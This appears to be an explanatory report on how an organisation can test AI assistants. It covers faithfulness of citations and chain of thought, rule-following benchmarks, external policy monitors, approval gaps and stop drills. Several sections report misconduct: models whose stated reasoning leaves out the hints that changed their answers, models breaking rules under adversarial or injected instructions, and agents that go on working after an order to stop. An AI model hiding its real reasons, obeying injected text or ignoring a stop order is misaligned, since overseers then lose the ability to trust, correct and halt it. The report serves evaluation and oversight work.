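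They did not measure how often the model would have cited those documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with that control:

1. The model answers from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four words from a sentence into a passage that the model did not cite for it. The passage that it did cite stays in place.
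3. They ask again and check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.
4. They subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage without the planted words.

In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that sentence to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

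The control matters most for passages that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. On one dataset, the model cited all 69 such passages before the planting and 58 of them afterwards, so the high rate afterwards does not by itself show post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the rate was 13%.

Their main results concern relevant passages that the model had not cited. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage. The last three models are search agents that other developers trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards for correct final answers.

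| Dataset | Source of passages | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | Web | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the first column as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three datasets, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven. The extra training brought no detectable gain, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because a reward for the right answer does not penalise the model for citing the wrong passage. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search,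 as they had been trained to do.

The test is better evidence that models choose citations partly by matching words than that they answer from memory. When a citation moves to the altered passage, the model may still have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong citation number. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the model might even be following the instruction to cite the passages, because the altered passage does contain the words. The "one in seven" figure also doesn't measure how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use, since the retailer's documents do not usually contain phrases copied from the assistant's replies.

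For their main measure, the researchers could assume a control rate of zero without running the control, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. This assumption holds if identical input always gives identical output. It would not hold for GPT-5.4, given the changes that Selvam and Ghosh found, so a retailer testing a hosted model has to run the control.

### What happens inside the model

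In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that determine whether it cites. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how much each change made the model more or less likely to write an opening bracket instead of a full stop.

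The citation decision depended on many parts of the network. Early layers matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question, and the middle layers carried that signal forward. Disrupting one component in the middle layers removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could produce it. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may run in parallel with answering and depend on shallow cues such as a shared name. This would explain why planted words can change a citation without changing the answer.

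They also restored more than 90% of missing citations by making the components they had found 20% stronger, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. So a developer could make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its documents.

The inference about parallel processes is tentative because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not check whether the two processes overlap. They also studied one small model, mainly with one document at a time. *FACTUM* (2026) further complicates the inference because it found that correct citations were accompanied by strong activity in the part of the network associated with stored knowledge, so a model may use memory and documents together.

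### How far the results carry to large commercial systems

None of these percentages is a sound estimate for a leading commercial model in 2026. Most of the experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Command R+ is much larger, but it dates from 2024 and the researchers ran a compressed version of it. The work on GPT-5.4 measured which sources received credit, not which ones the model relied on.

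Related experiments on larger models have had mixed results. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) confirmed the earlier finding that models told to answer only from a document nearly always do, even when the document is false. They did so 95% to 99% of the time across eight configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so models seem to rarely answer from memory when strictly instructed not to.

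In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose claims conflicted with what the models had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only 66.7% of those claims as written, and within the Llama family the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Many of the documents contained health misinformation or social bias, which Claude often openly refused to summarise. A returns policy is unlikely to provoke such refusals, but a tester who changes its time limit to 3,000 days may end up measuring the model's resistance to an obvious error.

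The retailer can run the altering and planting tests on its own assistant, even if the provider reveals nothing about the model, because both need only edited documents and repeated runs.

### When a correct citation is enough

Whether the model used a cited source arguably doesn't matter to a reader who checks that source. If clause 4 gives the customer 30 days, the customer has 30 days, wherever the model got the number. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) supports this view with its notion of a corroborative source, which would remain valid if a different model had made the same statement.

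The objection is right about looking up a rule, as long as the reader opens the source, understands it and has the version that applies. These conditions are easy to meet for one sentence about a returns window but harder to meet in law or medicine. Wallat and colleagues point out that readers in these fields may need considerable expertise to judge whether a complex document supports a claim.

A correct citation is not enough to explain why a system made a decision. Suppose the credit assistant refuses a shopper and cites the lending rule on missed payments. She has missed two, so the rule supports the refusal. But if the assistant would have refused her even without the missed payments, because of her address, the citation does not give the real reason. In ISO/IEC's terms it is a justification, not a rationale, and it would not meet the EU Court of Justice's requirement to give the principles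 "actually applied". The retailer can check by rerunning the case without the missed payments.

Faithfulness also matters for correcting errors. If the assistant gives the wrong limit and cites an outdated page, replacing that page will fix the error only if the model got the limit from it.

For refunds, the retailer can avoid much of this uncertainty because code makes the decision. That code can record which clause and version it took the limit from, and the application can build the citation from that record. The citation is then faithful to the decision, even if the model writes the sentence around it.

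## Experiments on whether stated reasons are the real ones

When the model makes the decision instead of code, there is no record of the reason. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant decide whether a leaking espresso machine was faulty or the customer damaged it. An employee has written "probably misuse" in the order record. The assistant refuses the refund and explains that limescale has worn out a seal. Limescale may be the real reason, or the note may have changed the decision.

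The retailer could look for the reason in several kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | How people obtain it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason written afterwards | Someone asks the model why it refused, and it writes a reply from the conversation so far. | Considerations that would support the decision |
| Chain of thought | The model writes out steps before it decides. | Intermediate conclusions that the decision used |
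| Word-importance scores | Software removes one word at a time and measures how the decision's probability changes. | Words to which the decision is sensitive |
| Measurements of internals | Researchers read or alter the numbers that the model calculates. | Influences that appear in no text |

A reason written afterwards is the easiest of these to produce, but it can be wrong even about simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

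A chain of thought is more likely to be the real reason than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and can use the earlier steps as it goes. But the employee's note is also in the model's input, and the model may use it without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is debatable, as they partly acknowledge, because a faithful account of unsound reasoning would fail it.

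Many developers don't ask whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on chain of thought as an account of how the model works, either in their methods or in their safety arguments.

### The first tests, in 2023

Turpin and colleagues looked for influences on models' answers that their stated reasoning left out. They reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same place, such as B. On a new question, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it without ever mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

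Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself and checked whether the answer moved. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four versions of this test:

- **Cut:** stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer.
- **Corrupt:** put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
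- **Paraphrase:** reword the first part, keep its meaning and let the model write the rest.
- **Fill:** replace all the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots.

The answer should change in every version except the paraphrase. In the espresso machine example, a tester could change "limescale has worn out the seal" to "the seal is clean" and let the assistant continue. If the assistant still refuses the refund, the decision probably didn't depend on that step.

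As with removing a document, an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If a question is easy for a model, it can answer without the reasoning, even if the reasoning describes a method it would have used. This may explain an odd result in Lanham and colleagues' data, which *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-examines. In one family of models, the 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger models did. The smaller models may have been too weak to benefit from reasoning, and the larger ones may not have needed it.

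The four tests also measure different things. Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one test at a time, then checked their scores on the other three tests. Those scores improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and in 51 of 72 on another, compared with about 36 expected by chance. A vendor's good result on one test therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence about the others.

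### Misleading hints in twelve open models

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic developed Turpin's approach into a test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 openly available models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

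1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 41,832 runs, hints written as text changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted this rate poorly, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers may have changed by chance.

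The type of hint mattered too. Young also scored the cases with a different classifier, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models:

| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
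| The model itself chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists B as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer, B, by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The employee's note about misuse most resembles the professor's opinion, and for that hint the two classifiers disagree most.

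### How the judge changes the result

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, attributes the disagreement to different standards. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues for B on other grounds, the keyword search counts this as faithful, but Sonnet may not. For the professor hint, 883 cases passed the keyword search and panel but failed Sonnet's test, while only two passed Sonnet's test but failed the keyword search and panel.

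Across all the hints, measured faithfulness was 82.6% with the keywords and panel and 69.7% with Sonnet. Young reports 74.4% for the keywords alone, but that figure is doubtful because the paper's own breakdown by hint type implies about 82%. The models' ranking also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the keywords and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%.

Young does not say which classifier is right, and there are no human labels to settle it. The stricter standard makes more sense for the retailer. If the assistant writes "an employee suspects misuse, but I will judge this independently" and then refuses because of the note, it tells the reader that the note exists but misleads them about its effect.

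The choice of judge model also affects results for newer commercial models. Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) repeated the hint test on 30 models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini versions. When Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the measured faithfulness rate was close to Chen and colleagues' 39%, but it was far higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts.

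Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints. The Redwood project found that all ten Claude models it tested still followed some wrong hints, though the newer ones did so less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed a user's opinion, but it followed a small black square beside an option in 24% of eligible questions. The author designed the experiments, had an automated research system run them, and was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

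The project also found that all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the author removed questions that the models sometimes got right without help. Tests that use only wrong hints, like Young's, may therefore overstate how open models are about outside influences that point to the right answer.

### Whether an incomplete account can be faithful

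Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affected a calculation spread across a whole network, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete but still describe part of what the model did.

In tests, three small models left the hint out of their reasoning in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Replacing that reasoning with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. The reasoning had therefore affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

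They then separated the two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it. With the hint added, these become $x_h$ and $c_h$, and $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The retailer could measure the indirect effect by taking the limescale argument that the assistant wrote when it could see the note and inserting it into a case without the note. If the probability of refusal rises from 30% to 55%, the argument accounts for 25 percentage points of the note's influence. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions.

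This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the model's answer. It doesn't make the reasoning a good explanation, though, because the reader still doesn't learn why the model wrote that argument and not another. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes this mechanism, in which hidden information nudges the model's choices while the text remains plausible. A partial account may be enough for a developer looking for a bug, but a customer who wants to contest the refusal needs to know about the note.

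Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They had the models write up to 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the models left out the hint mostly because space was limited. But this measure, like pass@k, requires only one success among many attempts, so a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt is enough to produce 89% over 16 attempts. Their judge also detected only 31% of the real mentions, although their results held when they excluded every text containing words from the hint.

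METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that reasoning can omit things and still let an observer detect what the model is doing, especially when the model needs to write out its steps to do it. METR gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were plain, and others had to be worked out, for example by adding 4,002 to the number of characters in a phrase. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

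METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. That false-alarm rate would be a burden in ordinary use. If a hidden influence affected 100 of 10,000 decisions, o3 would catch about 99 but also flag about 376 sound decisions, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

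The note about misuse also differs from METR's complex clues because the assistant can use it without having to work anything out. The detector did nearly as well on simple clues, but the problems were so hard that a correct answer without a proper derivation looked suspicious. A refusal based on the note can come with an ordinary argument about limescale. METR's results are therefore more useful for detecting elaborate misconduct than for explaining routine decisions.

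### Intervening inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can avoid relying on what it writes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published such a test in September 2026. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal numbers into a small set of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They applied it to five models with up to 9 billion parameters:

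1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record which features are active as it answers.
2. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and they record the active features again.
3. They find the features that were active both times.
4. They remove those features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of faithfulness because the direct answer then depends on the same concepts that are present after the reasoning.

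Removing the shared features usually had a large effect, while removing the same number of other features had almost none. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An auditor who finds that a model's internal activity looks similar with and without reasoning has therefore learned little about what caused the answer.

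Wang and colleagues also found that some concepts that strongly affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning. Their score can't detect these omissions because it compares internal activity at the moment of answering, not the text, so misleading reasoning could accompany a high score. They used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes cases where reasoning changed the answer.

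### Stable importance scores

Word-importance scores need no access to the model's internals. In the simplest method, software removes each word $w$ in turn and runs the model again:

$$\text{importance of } w = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{whole text}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{text without } w)$$

Suppose the assistant's probability of refusing is 0.90. Removing the word "misuse" lowers it to 0.50, while removing "leaks" instead lowers it to 0.88. The words' scores are these drops, 0.40 and 0.02, which suggests that the note influenced the refusal. As with documents, repetition in the text can hide a real influence.

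Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested how stable such scores are. They work at Workday, which sells software for finance and human resources. They compared two older encoder models, which read a text and assign it a label, with four decoder models, the type behind chat assistants. They made small changes to reviews and news articles, such as typos, missing words and altered word order, and checked whether the most important word changed:

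| Model | Type | Most important word changed | Label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 47.5% | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 46.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Decoder | 14.7% | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | Decoder | 15.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | Decoder | 11.9% | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | Decoder | 8.3% | 98.5% |

The encoders almost never changed their label, but the word that supposedly explained the label changed in 47% of cases on average. Zhang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that auditors objected to this in human-resources and financial screening because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk flag.

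The decoders did much better, averaging 12.5%, but the study can't show that their design is the reason, because the smallest decoder had more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder. The scoring may also have affected the comparison. The published formula compares the position of the top word, not the word itself, so deleting an earlier word could count as a change even if the top word stayed the same. Ties may also go to the leftmost word. If so, the first word would keep ranking top for a very confident model whose probabilities hardly move, and the model would appear stable.

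Stable explanations are also expensive. Explaining a 100-word text takes 101 model runs, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that explanations from the largest model cost 636 times as much as those from BERT. They recommend large decoders partly because they believe the EU AI Act requires consistent explanations, but the Act does not clearly require them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly stable explanation can still be false. For example, the retailer could program its assistant to give limescale as the reason for every refusal. That reason would stay the same whatever typos the customer made, but it would be false whenever the assistant had refused because of the note.

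### What customers of commercial models see

Most organisations can't run all these tests because they don't receive the full reasoning. Anthropic states in its documentation that customers never see Claude's raw chain of thought. They can get a summary, but many models omit it by default. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview among them. The Redwood project found that all the GPT and Gemini models it tested also exposed only summaries.

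Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the rest, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A retailer can store the encrypted text in its logs, but an auditor can't read it. AWS's *Extended thinking* adds that customers pay for the full reasoning, not the summary, and that the instructions given to the summarising model may change. The explanations in the retailer's logs could therefore change even if the assistant reasons as before.

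The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning when checking whether a model used a hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and final answers of the same 12 open models for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, 55.4% contained such words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both texts, 0.5% only in the answer and 11.8% in neither. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained such words in 93% of its cases, but none of its 819 answers did.

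These figures don't show that the models were hiding anything. The prompt required them to select one option, not to list their influences, and a short answer leaves out most things. Some of the search words, such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", are also common enough to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Still, a customer who reads only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

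The tests that an organisation can run depend on its access:

| What the organisation has | Tests it can run |
|---|---|
| An open model on its own machines | All of them, including changes to the reasoning and the model's internals |
| A hosted model that returns a summary | Insert a hint or change a fact, then compare the decision and the summary |
| A hosted model that returns only the answer | Insert a hint or change a fact, then compare decisions |

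Word-importance scores also require the probability of each decision. If the provider does not supply this probability, the retailer can estimate it by repeating the request.

The retailer can run the espresso machine case 50 times with the employee's note and 50 times without it. If the assistant refuses 40 times with the note and 15 times without, the note affects the decision, even if the assistant gives limescale as the reason. The retailer could then stop sending employees' notes to the model, which would keep them from influencing decisions without anyone having to explain how they did.

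## Tests of whether an organisation can direct, limit and stop a system

Leaving the employee's note out of the input works whatever the model would have done with it. Telling the model to ignore the note works only if the model complies. The retailer could also let the assistant decide and have an employee reverse the bad refusals. These are three different layers of control, and each needs its own test:

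| Layer | In the returns assistant | What enforces it | What a tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The standing instructions forbid refunds above €200 without approval | The model's compliance | How often replies and tool calls break the rule |
| External limits | The refund tool rejects any payment that would take an order's total refunds above €200 until an employee approves it | Code and permissions outside the model | Whether any payment can avoid the check |
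| Intervention | An employee pauses the assistant, takes over the conversation or reverses a refund | The employee, and the software that carries out the order | What still happens after the order, and how much of it the retailer can undo |

### Rules that conflict with a request

To measure rule-following, researchers put a company rule in the model's standing instructions and send it some requests that fit the rule and some that conflict with it. The requests that fit are necessary because an assistant that refused everything would never break a prohibition. Code can check compliance with an exact rule, such as a ban on one tool. For a rule about meaning, such as "do not give legal advice", researchers usually have another model judge the reply.

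McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations in this way, running every scenario five times. They wrote the same rules at three levels of strictness and had a user ask directly for something that each rule forbade:

| Wording of the rule | Mean compliance |
|---|---|
| The plain rule | 78.3% |
| The rule, with clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override it | 93.2% |
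| All of the above, with a set refusal that the model must give | 85.0% |

Firmer wording raised scores a lot at first, but scores then fell. With the strictest wording, a model passed only if it kept the rule and gave the prescribed refusal, so a model that refused in its own words failed. This may be why DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. The scores do not show whether models broke the original rule more often. A retailer that adds a scripted refusal to its instructions should score the script and the rule separately.

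*DIAL* (2026) argues that prompting does not give reliable fine control over how strictly a model follows an instruction, and proposes a numerical setting for this instead. The method edits the model's internal values, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

The kind of rule affected compliance as much as the wording did. Models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all tools except those listed 70.4% of the time, and a ban on all tools 53.2% of the time. If the retailer wants to suspend refunds for a day, it should disconnect the refund tool instead of telling the model not to use it.

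Average compliance was 84.6% when the conflicting instruction came from the user, but 69.6% when it was in a document or other tool output. A detailed warning in the standing instructions raised Grok 4.20's compliance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. The retailer would have to test such a warning on its own model.

Nearly all the scenarios contained a conflict, whereas most customers do not challenge the rules, so these rates do not estimate how often an assistant breaks rules in ordinary use. On the requests without a conflict, the models succeeded 96.6% of the time in the user tests and 98.3% in the document tests. The averages also combine models whose overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

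### Company policies over several messages

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, tested models on rules more like a company's own. They had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries and kept 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. A policy might, for example, forbid a school's assistant from editing students' essays, which most models would otherwise do.

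When the researchers asked GPT-4o for something prohibited without giving it the policy, 9.6% of its replies were clear violations. Putting the policy in the standing instructions reduced this to 0.2%. The researchers then tested longer conversations. In the ordinary ones, the user made a few permitted requests before a prohibited one. In the adversarial ones, another model tried to obtain a violation over as many as seven turns.

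| Model | One message | Ordinary conversation | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

Conversation length alone made little difference, since five of the six models did at least as well in ordinary conversations as with single messages. The adversarial figures are high partly because the researchers planned up to five attempts on each rule and counted the rule as broken if any attempt succeeded, much as pass@5 counts a task as solved. If the attempts were independent, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to about 5.6% per attempt, and Qwen3 8B's 84.4% to about 31%.

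All six models are old, so the retailer shouldn't use these percentages for a current one. The gap between the columns is more useful, because a test with polite requests would have shown almost no difference between GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, although one was three times as likely as the other to fail against a determined user. The models also had no tools in the study, so it couldn't test a rule such as the €200 refund limit.

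### When the judge is wrong

The judge's threshold can change a result as much as the model does. Varshney and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only 5s as violations in their main results. For Llama 3.1 8B, also counting 4s would have raised the single-message failure rate from 3.9% to 12.4%.

They also compared the judge with two people on a small sample of GPT-4o's adversarial conversations. They measured agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

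$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa was 0.73 between the two people but only 0.51 between people and the judge. If chance agreement were 50%, the two people would have agreed on about 87% of conversations, and the judge would have agreed with them on about 76%.

McCauley and colleagues did better, grading with code wherever they could and using a judge for 1,103 of 2,688 scenarios. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched human labels on all 300 replies in a test sample. But the sample had only 60 replies for each of the five kinds of judgement, and a judge with an error rate of nearly 5% could still get all 60 right.

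Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead a company whose assistant rarely breaks the rules. Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $s$ the share of violations that the judge detects and $f$ the share of compliant replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = sv + f(1-v)$$

Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in 1% of replies, and the judge detects 90% of violations ($s$) and wrongly flags 2% of good replies ($f$). The measured rate $m$ is then 2.9%, almost three times the true rate $v$, and about two in three flags are wrong. If people have labelled enough replies to estimate $s$ and $f$, the retailer can estimate the true rate from $v = (m-f)/(s-f)$. It can also have an employee read every flagged reply.

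The judge's instructions also need care. Rabanser and colleagues told their judge to flag refunds larger than the customer had paid, but not to flag an agent that rightly refused to cancel a booking. Without the second instruction, a judge might penalise an agent for following the policy.

### Using a model to screen requests

A company can also have a model check each request against its policies before the assistant sees it. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested six openly available models on this task, using 225 requests and nine policies for a technology company. One policy forbids requests for access to session cookies. A model scored a point for passing a compliant request or naming the one policy that a non-compliant request violated.

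The best result was 55.11%, from gpt-oss-120B. About 53% of the requests were compliant, so a program that approved everything would have scored almost as well. A model with only a billion parameters scored 53.33% in roughly that way, passing nearly all the compliant requests but naming the right policy for only two of about 105 violations. The paper uses such scores to argue for small models, but the argument is unconvincing if the purpose is to stop bad requests.

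The larger model had the opposite problem and wrongly flagged 46% of the compliant requests. The test was deliberately hard, because many of those requests shared words or meaning with the policies. The scoring may also understate how many non-compliant requests a model would stop, since flagging one under the wrong policy earned no credit. Even so, a filter that rejected nearly half of these compliant requests would be useless to the retailer.

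### Limits outside the model

Code is a better choice when a rule depends on recorded facts, such as a date, an amount or an approval. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). It checks every tool call against written rules before the call takes effect. If a call breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else.

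The researchers translated the airline and retail policies of a later version of *τ-bench* into such rules. They then ran three models on 164 tasks, four times each, with and without the monitor. The models had the policy in their instructions in both cases. With the monitor, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

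Most of the benefit came from tasks where the monitor blocked something. On airline tasks with at least one block, success rose by 31.1 percentage points. Here a limit made the agent more useful as well as safer, because the monitor caught mistakes while the agent could still correct them. The monitor typically took less than a millisecond to decide.

Such a system guarantees compliance only with the rules that someone has written. If the retailer forgets to exclude gift cards, the monitor will allow refunds on them. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a language model asked to translate a policy into code can omit a clause or invent one, so people have to check that every clause of the policy appears in the code and that every rule in the code comes from the policy. The monitor also can't control a payment that reaches the bank by a route it does not watch.

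An agent's written replies are harder to limit than its actions. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, attackers hid instructions in the agent's documents. After the researchers excluded attacks whose tool calls the monitor fully blocked, the few that still succeeded all involved the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not check. Similarly, the retailer's code can block a €500 refund but cannot stop the agent from promising one in a message.

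### Approval steps that do not hold

A required approval is the most familiar external limit, and companies usually rely on ready-made software for it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five another action could go ahead during the pause.

This happens because a model can request several tool calls at once and the framework may run them in parallel, but the approval step pauses only its own branch. Suppose the assistant asks an employee to approve a €240 refund and, in the same step, e-mails the customer that the money is on its way. The e-mail goes out while the employee is still reviewing the request, and rejecting the refund will not recall it.

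Khan tested this on one framework with four models and three tasks chosen to provoke the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count ranged from 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o to none for a DeepSeek model, depending on how often each model requested actions together. When Khan sent every action through a separate program that held it until the decision, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

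The problem is probably rarer in ordinary customer service. On the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*, the two models tested mostly made changes one at a time, though GPT-4o sometimes put two in one batch. None of the 71 batches that contained an action needing approval also contained a harmless lookup.

Whether an action waits for approval also depends on where the approval step sits in the workflow. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval step went ahead during the pause, while none of the 363 scheduled after it did. The retailer can avoid the problem by making every action that depends on the approval, including the e-mail, wait for the decision. It can test this by leaving a refund unapproved for an hour and checking the payment and e-mail records.

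### Stop drills

A stop drill should measure at least the time to halt and the number of actions completed after the order to stop. The clock should run until the last change in the retailer's records, not until the screen shows "stopped". If the screen changes after one second but a payment goes through after 12, the time to halt is 12 seconds.

Asking the model to stop is unreliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents check the health of a server and sent an order to stop after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 trials, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. When the order came as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same task, although its order came only in the output of a command.

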